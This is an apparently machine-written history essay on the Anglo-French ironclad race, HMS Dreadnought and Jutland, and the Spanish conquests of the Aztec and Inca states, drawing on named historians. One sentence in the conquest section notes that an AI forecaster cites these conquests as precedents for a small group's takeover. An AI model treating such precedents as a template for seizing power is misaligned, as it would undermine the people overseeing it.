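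Historians disagree about how serious the threat was. Lambert argues that Palmerston only half believed in an invasion and never thought the ironclads a grave danger, because he assumed Britain would answer them. He sees the scare as a way to pay for defences that would let Britain ignore French pressure. Fuller replies that the navy's professional leaders were frightened. Early in 1861 the admirals on the Board of Admiralty warned that France might gain "the command of the Channel" the next spring. Fuller's later book, *Empire, Technology and Seapower*, argues more broadly that the Royal Navy of these years was much less secure than many historians have supposed.

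The building record gives each side some support. In February 1861 Somerset feared that by the following summer France would have 16 ironclads to Britain's seven. At the end of May 1862 France had five and Britain had two. Somerset had greatly overestimated how fast French yards would build, but the ratio between the fleets was slightly worse for Britain than he had feared. Gladstone guessed in July 1861 that the French would not be ready for at least four years, and he was closer to the truth about the ten new ships.

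### Could France have used its lead?

France did not try to use its advantage in 1862. Lambert argues that Napoleon III had never planned to invade Britain. In his account, Napoleon wanted British support for redrawing Europe's borders, including French gains in Belgium, Savoy and the Rhineland, and built the fleet to make refusal look dangerous. In 1860 the French ambassador warned that Britain's dockyards would be destroyed if it did not back France over the union of the Danubian Principalities, in what is now Romania.

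The threat had a military basis. Dockyards such as Portsmouth had relied on difficult approaches and on forts whose small smoothbore guns could do little to an armoured steamer. In May 1859 France ordered four floating batteries for attacking coasts, but it could safely use them against Britain only after winning control of the Channel. The batteries it ordered in 1860 were mainly for defending its own harbours. Lambert infers from this that the French already expected to lose the contest at sea. But the 1860 programme also included ten seagoing ironclads, so they had probably not given up altogether.

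Lambert also argues that Palmerston's forts neutralised the French ironclads, although he concedes that little of the work was finished when Palmerston died in 1865. Portsmouth's physical defences were still weak when France's advantage was greatest, so in 1862 the forts could have deterred France only by showing that Britain was willing to pay.

A surprise attack that summer might therefore have done great damage, but it is much harder to see how it could have led to lasting control. France would have sent six ironclads, untested in battle, against Britain's two ironclads, dozens of wooden steam battleships and about 200 gunboats, most of them in reserve at Portsmouth. Even a successful raid there would have left the private shipyards untouched, and one critic at the time thought these more valuable than the royal ones. British plans for such a war included an assault on Cherbourg, in which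 gunboats and mortar vessels would open the attack and the main fleet would finish it.

Lambert notes that France also had to expect the German powers to take advantage of a war with Britain, and in 1862 there was no dispute over which either government would have run such a risk. The lead in ironclads might have won France a battle, but it did not offer a plausible way to win the war.

The naval build-up may have brought France some influence before the ironclads arrived. Lambert writes that British naval weakness constrained Palmerston's policy towards Italy in 1859. Britain was weak then because France had nearly as many wooden steam battleships; *Gloire* was still a year from completion. By 1860 a new French foreign minister had concluded that Britain would fight or form a coalition if France pushed too hard. Italy then united in a form that suited Britain better than the loose federation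 Napoleon III had wanted.

### *Warrior* as a deterrent

*Warrior* never fired a shot in battle, and her admirers credit her with keeping the peace. Scientific American's *H.M.S. Warrior* (1987) says she both deterred the enemy and started the arms race that made her obsolete. The second claim is doubtful, because France had ordered four ironclads before Britain ordered her. But Lambert describes two larger French ships, ordered a month after *Warrior*, as a response to her.

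There is little sign that *Warrior* alone deterred France. Palmerston complained in June 1862 that she was "a fine yacht, but not an efficient Ship of War", because her bow and stern had no armour. Fuller thinks her designers chose the wrong ship for the danger. If France threatened the Channel, Britain needed fully armoured ships for short voyages, but *Warrior* was a partially armoured long-range cruiser. In theory she could go anywhere, but in 1864 no dock outside England could take her. Lambert gives more weight to the deterrent effect of the whole reserve fleet and its ability to attack French harbours.

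The stronger case for *Warrior* concerns the United States. In November 1861, two weeks after her completion, an American warship stopped the British steamer *Trent* and seized two Confederate envoys. Britain threatened war, and President Lincoln released the men around Christmas. In a 2013 article, Fuller argues that fear of *Warrior* helped persuade him and so altered the course of the Civil War. American newspapers had made her famous, and Palmerston had urged months earlier that she go to the American station to make an impression. But Lincoln would have had good reason to give way even without *Warrior*, because he was already fighting one war and Britain had a large navy besides her.

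Whatever deterrent value *Warrior* had did not last. *Monitor* fought at Hampton Roads less than five months after *Warrior* entered service. Fuller argues that the British ship helped to inspire the American one, and Ericsson, who designed *Monitor*, said he hoped it would make the Admiralty doubt its own ironclads. But *Warrior*'s influence on the design was limited, since Ericsson had offered a similar one to Napoleon III in 1854. By October 1862 Lord Russell, the British foreign secretary, believed that European powers could recognise the Confederacy without war with Washington only if five of them acted together.

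### Guns against armour

*Warrior*'s 4.5 inches of iron could stop shot from most guns when construction began. In July 1862 the Admiralty tested the armour it planned for the next class, *Minotaur* and her two sisters, which had an extra inch of iron but much less timber behind it. A new 12-ton gun fired 150-pound shot at the target from 200 yards. The second shot went straight through, and after four heavy shots the target was useless. A British gun had thus pierced *Minotaur*'s armour five years before she entered service in 1867. Later in 1862 the engineer Joseph Whitworth sent a 70-pound shot through a copy of *Warrior*'s side.

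These trials hurt France more than Britain. Lambert reports that British plate was at least 25 per cent stronger than French plate and that a new six-ton British gun could pierce any French ironclad. France's guns were old muzzle-loaders with rifling added and could do little against armour. Lambert believes this helped persuade Napoleon III to abandon the race. But the British advantage was still mostly confined to trials. As late as October 1864 Palmerston told Gladstone that, apart from a few experimental pieces, British ships and coastal batteries had no guns that could pierce iron plates.

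Over the next fifteen years guns and armour grew together. Breemer gives these estimates for British guns and for the armour typical of their time:

| Year of design | Gun calibre | Gun weight | Projectile weight | Iron it could pierce | Armour of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1865 | 9 inches | 12 tons | 253 lb | 10 inches at 1,000 yards | 6 inches |
| 1868 | 10 inches | 18 tons | 406 lb | 12 inches at 1,000 yards | 9 inches |
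| 1871 | 12 inches | 35 tons | 707 lb | 15 inches at 1,000 yards | 12 inches |
| 1878 | 16 inches | 80 tons | 1,684 lb | 22 inches at 2,000 yards | 24 inches |

Breemer concludes that from 1865 guns consistently outperformed the heaviest armour afloat, though his own figures for 1878 are an exception at 2,000 yards. All his figures are calculated from trials at much shorter distances, and captains could not count on hitting at the angle and range assumed in the calculations.

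HMS *Inflexible*, begun in 1874 and ready for sea in 1881, carried 24 inches of iron armour. The armour weighed 3,275 tons, 28 per cent of the ship's weight, but protected only 30 per cent of her hull. *Warrior*'s armour had weighed 950 tons, a tenth of the ship's weight, and covered more than half her length. Even so, by the time *Inflexible* was launched, gunmakers had designs for guns that could pierce her thickest plates.

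In 1873 a French naval engineer, P. Dislère, counted the world's ironclads and found 318. Only 54 carried the 12 inches of iron that he thought necessary to resist a 12-inch gun at 2,000 yards. The other 264 were vulnerable, though almost all were less than fifteen years old. By contrast, Nelson's *Victory* was still fit for the line of battle at Trafalgar, when she was forty years old. Dislère expected navies to give up armour altogether. A British committee disagreed, because an armoured ship could still sink an unarmoured one while staying far enough away to be safe.

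Britain's early ironclads aged as fast as everyone else's. *Defence* and *Resistance*, completed in 1862, soon became second-class ships that slowed their fleets. By the time *Achilles*, an improved *Warrior*, joined the fleet in 1864, her armour was no longer among the best. But because ironclads aged so quickly, a navy had to keep replacing them, and Britain could afford to do so for longer than France.

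France kept innovating after it had fallen behind Britain in the number of ironclads. By the mid-1870s its breech-loading guns had greater range and penetration than Britain's muzzle-loaders. In 1872 France began building the first armoured warship to use steel extensively, and British yards followed seven years later. In 1874 the Royal Navy's chief designer visited a French steelworks to learn its methods, then ordered French steel for two British dispatch vessels.

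These later leads did not give France command of the sea either, because after 1870 it had a more urgent enemy on land. In the war with Prussia, French ironclads gathered in the North Sea and the Baltic but could not get past German mines and coastal guns. Lambert, in a review of *French Warships in the Age of Steam 1859-1914*, writes that the army had also taken the 30,000 men meant for landings. After its defeat, France put the army first. In 1872 the navy lost a quarter of its budget, and its fleet shrank from 439 vessels to 137.

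## Did HMS Dreadnought make older battleships worthless, and what did Britain gain?

HMS *Dreadnought* joined the Royal Navy in December 1906. She could outshoot and outrun any earlier battleship, and for nearly three years no other country had anything like her. Older battleships were no longer the leading ships in the main fleets, but they did not become worthless, and both sides used them in the First World War. Britain gained a head start in a naval race that it would probably have won anyway because of its larger industry and budget.

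By going first, Britain broke with the policy it had followed with ironclads, which was to let other navies move first. Ross (2010), in *Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution*, finds that this policy was still in force in late Victorian times. Admiral Sir John Fisher became First Sea Lord, the navy's professional head, in October 1904 and reversed it within months.

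### One calibre, eight guns at a time

Many officers valued a pre-dreadnought's lighter guns more than her four heavy ones. The lighter guns fired faster, so their crews could correct their aim more often. Fisher at first wanted ships armed mainly with 9.2-inch or 10-inch guns.

Heavy guns became more attractive once navies learned to hit at long range. Gunners found the range largely by trial and error, firing a salvo, watching the splashes and adjusting. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, British trials in the Mediterranean showed that about four shells had to land together, so that some fell short of the target and some beyond it. The target kept moving, so the next salvo had to follow quickly. With eight guns, a ship could fire four while the crews of the other four reloaded.

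All eight guns had to be of the same calibre. A 12-inch shell and a 9.2-inch shell aimed at the same target took different times to arrive and needed different corrections. Their splashes looked much alike from several miles away, so an officer who saw a splash short of the target could not tell which guns to adjust.

Fisher's design committee, which met from the end of 1904 into early 1905, settled on ten 12-inch guns. The committee finished before Japan's victory over Russia at Tsushima in May 1905, which people often credit with inspiring the ship. Naval Gazing, a website on warship history, reports that the designers started with six turrets and considered mounting some above others, but the blast from the guns ruled out the more ambitious layouts. *Dreadnought* had five turrets, including one on each side of the bridge, so she could fire eight guns to either side. At long range, that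 matched the firepower of almost any two existing battleships.

The turret layout was not ideal. According to History of War's *HMS Dreadnought*, one turret was always on the wrong side of the ship, and another could not fire towards the stern because a third stood behind it at the same height.

*Dreadnought* was also the first battleship with turbine engines, in which steam spins a set of blades. Earlier battleships used piston engines, which needed long overhauls and were liable to break down if the ship ran at full speed for long. Turbines were lighter and more reliable, and they let *Dreadnought* sustain almost 21 knots, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War.

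| | Typical pre-dreadnought | *Dreadnought* |
|---|---|---|
| 12-inch guns | 4 | 10 |
| 12-inch guns able to fire to one side | 4 | 8 |
| Medium guns | Several calibres | None |
| Engines | Pistons | Turbines |
| Speed | 15 to 18 knots | 21 knots |
| Building time in Britain | About 2 years | 14 months |
| Cost | About £1.5 million (*Lord Nelson* class) | £1.68 million to £1.79 million |

Critics first attacked Dreadnought's speed. Supporters argued that a fast fleet could choose the range and force a slower enemy to fight. In 1902 a Royal Navy lieutenant, Tristan Dannreuther, had calculated that a fleet's leading squadron needed an advantage of at least three knots. A tactical study from the U.S. Naval Institute (1907) found much less benefit. Its example was a line of eight ships, 400 yards apart and 2,800 yards long in all, turning one after another at the same point. The last ship reaches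 that point about five and a half minutes after the first at 15 knots, and about four and a half minutes after it at 18 knots. The three extra knots therefore save about a minute, or no time if all the ships turn at once.

Fisher's most persistent opponent was Rear Admiral Sir Reginald Custance, a former head of naval intelligence, who wrote against him in *Blackwood's Magazine* under the name "Barfleur". Fisher took him seriously enough to have the naval historian Julian Corbett give a public lecture in 1907 defending speed and heavy guns. Doubts about long-range fire persisted. The Spectator (1912) mocked the idea of destroying an enemy six or seven miles away, visible only to a few officers with powerful telescopes, and praised a book's finding that victory usually went to the commander who closed to "decisive range".

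The critics had a point about gunnery, because good shooting in peacetime trials did not guarantee hits on a manoeuvring enemy in smoke and mist. But they never showed that a pre-dreadnought would have done better than *Dreadnought* in the same conditions.

### A ship built in fourteen months

Portsmouth Dockyard laid Dreadnought's keel on 2 October 1905, launched her on 10 February 1906 and completed her that December. Fisher wanted her built quickly partly because he hoped this display of shipbuilding would make rivals hesitate over their own programmes.

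Part of that speed came from using guns and turrets already made for other ships. Sir William White, a former chief designer of the navy, complained in April 1906 that the dockyard could not build so quickly again and that the rush had disrupted work elsewhere. He also thought the Admiralty's price of £1,680,000 was far too low, because earlier budgets had paid for some of the parts. World War 1 Naval Combat's *Dreadnought Class Battleship* gives £1,785,683, about £106,000 more.

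Even at the higher figure, *Dreadnought* cost only about a fifth more than a battleship of the *Lord Nelson* class, the last British pre-dreadnoughts, and could fire twice as many 12-inch guns to one side. Lord Brassey, who edited the leading naval yearbook, had another worry about large ships. Two of them cost as much as three medium-sized battleships, and he disliked "putting so many eggs in the one basket".

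### How close were other navies?

The all-big-gun idea was already public when Fisher took office. In 1903 the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti published a sketch in *Jane's Fighting Ships* of an ideal battleship for Britain with twelve 12-inch guns. The same year Lieutenant Homer Poundstone of the US Navy proposed one with twelve 11-inch guns. Britain's own designers had sketched ships with heavy guns of a single calibre in 1902 and 1903. Matthew Wright, in a 2024 article for Navy General Board, notes that the American and Japanese navies were working on the concept in 1904 and that the German navy office began studying it that year.

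The United States was designing its first equivalents, *South Carolina* and *Michigan*, before *Dreadnought* was finished. But yards began building them only in December 1906, the month *Dreadnought* entered service, and took until early 1910 to complete them. The new type would therefore have appeared without Fisher, though probably about three years later.

### Why did Fisher build her?

Historians have argued since the 1960s over why Fisher wanted *Dreadnought*, and their answers affect whether the ship counts as a success. The American historian Arthur Marder, whose *From the Dreadnought to Scapa Flow* (1961–70) shaped most later accounts, argued that Fisher saw Germany as the future enemy and used the ship to make a complacent navy prepare for war.

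Jon Sumida (1989) thought money was the main reason. Britain's government was close to the limit of what it would spend on ships, and Fisher needed to get more fighting power from each pound. Charles Fairbanks (1991) agreed that economy mattered, but added that ships with one calibre of gun needed fewer kinds of ammunition and shot better. He also complained that Marder had barely discussed the other new type Fisher ordered in 1905, the *Invincible* class. These three ships, later known as battlecruisers, carried battleship guns but were faster than battleships and had thinner armour. Fairbanks thought Fisher wanted them mainly to protect trade against French raiders, and that *Dreadnought* was a by-product of this unfinished project.

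Angus Ross takes that argument furthest in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, where he calls the ship a technology demonstrator that Fisher built to prove turbines and uniform guns before replacing the battleship with his fast cruisers. In May 1904 Fisher had asked what use there was for battleships as the navy knew them, and answered "NONE!" The 1905–6 naval budget included only one battleship and four large armoured cruisers, later cut to three.

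Ross suggests three reasons why Fisher rushed the battleship. A turbine-driven battleship would convince doubters who measured sea power in battleships. Politicians and the public would insist on some battleships anyway, so these might as well be good ones. And Fisher could hurry the work at Portsmouth, a royal dockyard he had once run, but not at the private firm that had designed *Invincible*.

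The haste backfired because the first battlecruiser was not ready until the autumn of 1908, almost two years after *Dreadnought*, and in the meantime the Admiralty had to order ships with only the battleship to judge by. Fisher set up a committee, made up largely of his own supporters, to consider merging the two types, but it recommended building more *Dreadnoughts*.

Wright modifies this account. Fisher's official papers from 1904 to 1907 show him working towards a fast battleship with full armour rather than a thinly protected cruiser. Wright warns that Fisher's private writings are so full of exaggeration, and even lies, that a historian can use them to prove almost anything.

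Later work has again emphasised Germany. In a chapter of *Jutland, History, and the First World War* (Morgan-Owen, 2017), Matthew Seligmann argues that the French and Russian threat was too weak to explain British policy. In October 1903 the Admiralty counted 22 British armoured cruisers under construction, against ten French and no Russian ones. He thinks the battlecruisers were originally meant to counter four very fast German passenger liners. Germany could arm these liners in wartime to attack merchant ships, and no British cruiser could catch them.

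In *Evolution or Revolution?*, Seligmann and Morgan-Owen also object to writing the history of a large department around one man's plans, especially plans he never carried out. They see gradual adaptation where both Marder and his critics saw a revolution. In a companion article, *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory*, Seligmann accuses Marder's critics of dismissing inconvenient Admiralty papers as a smokescreen and assuming that the papers they need have been destroyed.

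Ross offers the better explanation of why *Dreadnought* came first and so fast. But Seligmann's account fits what Britain did next. Whatever Fisher privately intended, Britain used his invention for a battleship race. By August 1914 the navy had ordered 32 battleships of the new kind, and it stationed its dreadnoughts facing Germany across the North Sea.

### Did Britain throw away its lead?

Critics accuse Fisher of letting Germany start again almost level by making pre-dreadnoughts obsolete, since Britain had many more of them. Germany's navy minister, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, thought so too at first. According to Ferreiro's review of *The Dreadnought and the Edwardian Age*, Tirpitz saw a "golden opportunity" because both navies now stood at "point zero". He later regretted deciding to take it.

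The historian John Brooks made the most careful case against Fisher in *Dreadnought: Blunder, or Stroke of Genius?* (2007). He accepts that ships like *Dreadnought* may have been inevitable, but argues that Britain could have kept building improved *Lord Nelsons*, in line with its old policy, until another country built such a ship. A delay would have suited Britain because it was already ahead.

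Judging by the American ships, waiting might have gained Britain about three years. Their builders would have had no completed British ship to worry about, but Germany was also interested in all-big-gun ships, so the gain could have been smaller. A study that Wright cites concludes that the *Lord Nelsons* themselves provoked the first German all-big-gun designs. Building more of them might therefore have brought on the competition that Brooks thinks they would have delayed. Britain would also have spent those years paying for ships that would soon be second-rate.

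Britain's old lead did shrink. In 1907 Fisher told King Edward VII that a secret paper by Tirpitz rated the British navy four times as strong as the German. 1914-1918-online counts 29 British dreadnoughts and battlecruisers against 17 German ones at the outbreak of war in 1914, or 1.7 to one. These figures measure different things, and the first comes secondhand through Fisher, but the decline is clear.

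It is less clear that *Dreadnought* was to blame. Germany had been expanding its fleet since the turn of the century, and Seligmann says its ultimate goal was 60 battleships. Tirpitz reckoned that Britain would need at least 90 to be sure of beating them, and that it could not pay for or crew that many. A German fleet of 60 battleships would have cut into Britain's lead whatever their type.

### Germany stops, then builds

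In the same letter to the king, which he printed in his memoir *Memories* (1919), Fisher wrote that *Dreadnought* had "paralysed" Germany. By March 1907 Germany had not begun a battleship or large cruiser for eighteen months, while Britain had ten ships of the new types "built and building".

Only one of the ten was finished. In the memoir, Fisher went further and wrongly claimed that Britain had seven dreadnoughts "ready for battle" in May 1907. *Dreadnought* was the only one in service until the first battlecruiser was ready in the autumn of 1908.

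The pause was nevertheless real, and Fisher gave a plausible reason for it. Dreadnoughts were too big for the Kiel Canal, which let German warships move between the Baltic and the North Sea without sailing round Denmark. He put the cost of enlarging the canal and dredging harbours at £12.5 million, about as much as seven *Dreadnoughts*. He also pointed out that deeper German harbours would be open to attack by 33 British pre-dreadnoughts that had drawn too much water to enter them before. This argument treated Britain's older battleships as still useful, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the new ship had made Germany's useless.

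Britain used the pause mostly to save money rather than to build a large lead. In 1906 the Liberal government cut that year's order from four dreadnoughts to three after 120 of its own MPs protested at the expense. For 1907–8 the cabinet first approved two ships, then added a third after the Hague peace conference.

Fisher proposed to the king that Britain seize the German fleet without warning while this was still easy, as Nelson had attacked the Danes at Copenhagen in 1801. This was the only plan that might have turned Britain's three-year lead into lasting control, but nobody in power would consider it. Fisher thought it could "probably" be done without bloodshed, which seems very optimistic. Germans already feared such an attack, and Seligmann describes this "Copenhagen complex" as a regular theme in their popular culture.

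Meanwhile, Tirpitz had secured the money to build similar ships. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race*, the German navy bill of 1906 added the new types of ship to a programme of three large ships a year, which then rose to four. The first German dreadnought, *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, two years and ten months after *Dreadnought*. By then Britain also had its three battlecruisers.

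German naval spending rose from 259 million marks in 1906 to 419 million in 1909, largely because of the new ships. Seligmann argues that Britain deliberately drove up the price by building more ships than Germany and making each class larger and better armed, so Germany had to pay more to keep its place. Britain's tax system was better able to meet the expense. The economic historian Martin Daunton, whose chapter Ferreiro summarises, credits a more progressive income tax with paying for both dreadnoughts and old-age pensions.

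### The scare of 1909

Early in 1909 the Admiralty warned the government that Germany was secretly building faster than its published programme allowed. A public panic followed, and the government ordered eight new capital ships for the year instead of the four it had planned.

Radicals at the time called the scare a fraud, and many historians have agreed. Tirpitz later claimed that Fisher had admitted to the German naval attaché that he had engineered the scare. Fisher replied by telegram that Tirpitz was a liar. Seligmann (2010), in *Intelligence information and the 1909 naval scare*, re-examined the intelligence reports and found that the Admiralty had received information that Germany was ordering ships early and quietly stockpiling materials to build them quickly. Much of that information was accurate.

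That means the admirals did not invent the evidence, but it does not show that Germany could have overtaken Britain, and Germany never came close. The extra ships account for much of Britain's twelve-ship lead in 1914.

### How soon was *Dreadnought* out of date?

British designers sketched a better ship than *Dreadnought* before she was launched. Their design of 2 December 1905, known as X4, came two months after work on *Dreadnought* began. It had the same ten 12-inch guns and similar armour but a speed of 24 knots. The committee turned it down. X4 would have been a quarter heavier, so the navy could have had only three for the price of four *Dreadnoughts*, and it needed triple gun mountings that British firms did not yet make. Wright also quotes the committee's wish not to make *Dreadnought* obsolete until Britain had enough modern ships.

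*Dreadnought* outclassed every other battleship in 1906, but within about six years she was an ordinary member of the fleet. She served as flagship of the Home Fleet until 1911. The next year HMS *Orion* joined the navy with ten 13.5-inch guns, whose shells weighed roughly 40 per cent more than 12-inch shells of the same shape. *Orion* could fire all ten guns to either side, while *Dreadnought* could fire only eight of hers. Germany's *Kaiser* class displaced 24,700 tons, compared with *Dreadnought*'s 18,120.

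### Jutland

The two fleets met in force only once, at the Battle of Jutland, off the Danish coast, on 31 May and 1 June 1916. Britain had 37 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers there, and Germany had 21. *Dreadnought* missed the battle because of a refit.

Brooks, who wrote the chapter on Jutland in Morgan-Owen's collection, calls the battle a strategic victory but a tactical defeat for Britain. Britain lost three battlecruisers, three armoured cruisers and eight destroyers, while Germany lost one battlecruiser, one pre-dreadnought, four light cruisers and five destroyers. Britain had 6,768 killed and wounded, more than twice Germany's 3,058.

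The battle opened with six British battlecruisers under Vice-Admiral Sir David Beatty fighting five German ones. Beatty also had four new fast battleships, but he had let them fall more than seven miles behind. He closed at an angle that kept some of his turrets from firing, and his ships misjudged the range and failed to target one German ship. In this first phase they scored six hits and took at least 22. *Indefatigable* blew up, and *Queen Mary* soon did too. British propellant was more likely than German to turn a fire into an explosion that destroyed the ship. When the fast battleships caught up, they shot much better than the battlecruisers had.

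Beatty then drew the Germans north towards the main British fleet under Admiral Sir John Jellicoe. Jellicoe formed his battleships into a line across the head of the German column, so that most of his guns could fire while only the leading German ships could reply. Britain had built its dreadnoughts for this kind of battle. The German commander, Vice-Admiral Reinhard Scheer, escaped into the mist by having his ships reverse course almost simultaneously. He soon ran into the British line again and escaped a second time while his destroyers attacked to cover the retreat.

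At 7.22 that evening Jellicoe turned his battleships away from the destroyers' torpedoes and lost touch with Scheer for good. His critics argue that he should have chased the Germans. Brooks replies that Jellicoe could not see that the German line was in disorder, and that the torpedo danger to his rear ships was real. During the night the Germans fought their way past the rear of the British fleet and got home. Several British ships saw them but did not tell Jellicoe.

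Brooks doubts that Britain would have won outright even if someone had. At dawn Scheer could again have sent in his destroyers and withdrawn. Jellicoe would not have followed, because he had few destroyers left with him and had long worried about mines and torpedoes. Britain's advantage of 37 ships to 21 was enough to make Scheer retreat, but it did not let Jellicoe force him to fight.

### What older battleships could still do

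Scheer brought a squadron of pre-dreadnoughts to Jutland. British destroyers torpedoed one of them, *Pommern*, at daybreak, and she blew up. She was the only battleship either side lost. Torpedoes were just as dangerous to newer ships, so her loss is little evidence of how pre-dreadnoughts would have fared in a gun duel with dreadnoughts.

The Battle of the Falklands in December 1914 is better evidence of what the new designs could do to old ones, though the ships sunk were cruisers, not battleships. The battlecruiser *Invincible* and her sister *Inflexible* chased two German armoured cruisers, *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau*, and sank both with their heavier guns. The German ships could neither outrun them nor match them at long range. This was close to overmatch, and Fisher had wanted battlecruisers for hunting down cruisers in this way.

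Pre-dreadnoughts were more useful where no dreadnoughts opposed them. Their heavy guns could still bombard a coast, and an admiral could risk them in waters where he would not send his best ships. On 18 March 1915, Britain and France tried to force the Dardanelles, the strait leading to Constantinople, with a fleet made up mostly of pre-dreadnoughts. Mines sank three of them, and the attack failed. Losing these old ships did not weaken Britain in the North Sea, where losing three dreadnoughts would have mattered a great deal.

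Fisher, who had come out of retirement in 1914, wanted to use obsolete ships on a larger scale. Andrew Lambert, the historian of the ironclad race, describes the plan in another chapter of Morgan-Owen's collection. Old battleships and new shallow-draught gun vessels would first help the army clear the Belgian coast, then threaten the entrance to the Baltic, while the dreadnoughts stayed back to guard against the German fleet. Fisher hoped to cut off Germany's Swedish iron ore and so force the German fleet to come out and fight.

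The government never tried the scheme, and Lambert regards this as a great missed opportunity. But Corbett, who wrote the paper setting it out, did not know how Fisher would stop the Germans from closing the narrows with mines, and the failure at the Dardanelles gives good reason to share his doubts.

### Blockade, mines and submarines

Britain's dreadnoughts were valuable mainly because they deterred battles. They blocked the way out of the North Sea, and the German battle fleet spent most of the war in harbour. This protection allowed British cruisers and armed merchant ships to stop cargoes bound for Germany, and allowed Britain to move troops and food. David Lloyd George, prime minister from 1916, later wrote that without command of the sea there "could have been no armies on any battlefield".

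This control was incomplete. German warships shelled towns on the English coast early in the war and escaped. Germany still controlled the Baltic and traded across it with Sweden. Britain also did not stop all neutral trade, because it feared a quarrel with the United States. The blockade therefore worked slowly, and its contribution to Germany's defeat is hard to separate from that of the armies in France.

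Mines and submarines had meanwhile made the sea dangerous for even the strongest ships. Fisher had predicted in 1904 that within a few years submarines would make it impossible for any fleet to remain in the Channel or the Mediterranean. He was too pessimistic, because fleets learned to move behind screens of destroyers, but the danger still shaped Jellicoe's decisions at Jutland. *Dreadnought*'s own success in the war came in March 1915, when she rammed and sank the submarine *U-29*.

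Germany's most serious challenge at sea came in 1917, when its submarines attacked merchant shipping on a scale the Royal Navy struggled to contain. Battleships could do little to stop them, and Britain introduced nationwide food rationing the following year. The German battle fleet had not been decisively beaten when the war ended. Under the Armistice it sailed to internment at Scapa Flow, the British base in Orkney, where its crews sank most of it in June 1919.

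## How did small Spanish forces overthrow the Aztec and Inca states?

The Aztecs and Incas did not work iron and had neither horses nor gunpowder, so they could not respond to Spanish weapons with their own equivalents, as Germany did within three years of *Dreadnought*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 600 men, and Francisco Pizarro had less than a third as many at Cajamarca. Both faced far larger armies. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has cited their victories as precedents for a takeover by a small group.

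Local allies did most of the fighting. At the siege that destroyed the Aztec capital, Spaniards made up at most about one soldier in fifty. Their weapons mattered chiefly because they kept the Spaniards alive until those allies joined them.

### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

The Aztec empire was an alliance of three cities led by Tenochtitlan, which stood on an island in a lake where Mexico City is now. Its ruler, Moctezuma, took tribute from subject towns but mostly left their local rulers in charge.

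Cortés landed near modern Veracruz in April 1519. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, who served under him, counted 508 soldiers, 100 sailors and 16 horses. The Totonacs, a coastal people who paid tribute to the Aztecs, soon joined him. Cortés then marched inland to Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four provinces that the Aztecs had surrounded but not conquered.

Tlaxcala nearly ended Cortés's expedition. In *Xicotencatl*, Ross Hassig describes how a small party lured Cortés's horsemen into an ambush that killed one Spaniard and seventeen Tlaxcalans. A second ambush killed another Spaniard and four or five horses, and a battle the next day left sixty Spaniards and every remaining horse wounded. Then 10,000 Tlaxcalans attacked at night, when the Spaniards could not aim. Mounted lancers broke up the Tlaxcalan formations, which could not regroup in the dark.

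By then, Hassig writes, Cortés had lost more than 45 men, though the battles he describes account for only three of them. About 250 Spaniards remained, with ten wounded horses and fewer than a hundred native warriors. Hassig thinks the Spaniards would inevitably have lost if the war had gone on. But Tlaxcala's losses were heavy too, and its four rulers disagreed about what to do. They ordered their general, Xicotencatl the Younger, to stop fighting, but he refused until part of his army went home. On 23 September the Spaniards entered Tlaxcala as allies.

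Cortés went next to Cholula, which had recently left Tlaxcala's side for the Aztecs, and massacred its nobles. In Spanish accounts, he was responding to a plot involving a hidden Aztec army. Hassig finds no evidence of that army and suspects the Tlaxcalans wanted to test their new ally and recover the city.

In November Moctezuma let the Spaniards into Tenochtitlan. By their own account, they took him prisoner within days and governed through him. They had good reason to exaggerate his submission, and some historians doubt that he lost control so early.

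The arrangement collapsed in 1520. The governor of Cuba, whose authority Cortés had defied, sent a larger force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him. Cortés surprised Narváez at night and took over most of his men. Meanwhile, the garrison Cortés had left in Tenochtitlan killed many nobles at a festival, and the city rose against it. Cortés returned, but had to fight his way out on the night of 30 June, after Moctezuma's death. By Hassig's figures, more than 865 Spaniards and 1,000 Tlaxcalans were among the dead by the time the survivors reached Tlaxcala.

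Cortés's next attempt depended much more on allies. He won over part of the ruling family of Texcoco, a city on the lake shore, where he assembled thirteen brigantines (small warships with sails and oars). In a letter to the emperor Charles V, printed in Fitch's *Cortes Constructs Brigantines as Crucial Weapon* (2004), he listed his Spanish force in April 1521 as 86 horsemen, 118 archers and musketeers, more than 700 swordsmen and 18 cannon, most of them small. One of his three divisions had 35,000 to 40,000 native allies, according to another part of the letter, in Fitch's *Cortes Begins to Retake Tenochtitlan with Brigantines* (2004).

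The siege began in May. The attackers cut the city's fresh water supply and advanced along the causeways from the shore. On 30 June the Aztecs trapped one column and drove it back. Fitch's *Mexicas Sacrifice Spaniards* (2004) includes a passage in which Cortés admits to losing 35 or 40 Spaniards and more than 1,000 allies. Hassig, drawing on Díaz, puts the number of Spaniards captured at 68. Many allies left but later returned. The besiegers pulled down houses and filled canals with the rubble so that horses and cannon could move. The Spanish captured the last Aztec ruler, Cuauhtémoc, on 13 August.

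### Peru, 1532 to 1537

The Inca empire ran along the Andes from southern Colombia to Chile. In *Conquest of the Incas*, Lakeman (2025) estimates that there were only 100,000 ethnic Incas among 8 to 10 million subjects.

Pizarro's secretary, Francisco de Xerez, wrote an eyewitness report, which appears in English in Markham's *Reports on the Discovery of Peru* (1970). Pizarro sailed from Panama in January 1531 with 180 men and 37 horses, and reinforcements joined him on the coast. In September 1532, on the march inland, he had 67 horsemen and 110 foot soldiers. He let anyone who wished return to his new settlement at San Miguel, and nine men did.

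That leaves 168, the number Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* also gives for Cajamarca. The English text of Xerez lists 62 horsemen and 102 foot soldiers, a total of 164, but this is probably a slip, because his own subtraction should give 106 foot soldiers.

The Inca ruler, Atahualpa, let the Spaniards approach. Xerez describes an undefended mountain pass so steep that a few men could have held it against a great army. An envoy who had visited the Inca camp reported that Atahualpa's people knew about the horses, swords and guns, but answered that the Spaniards were few and had only two cannon.

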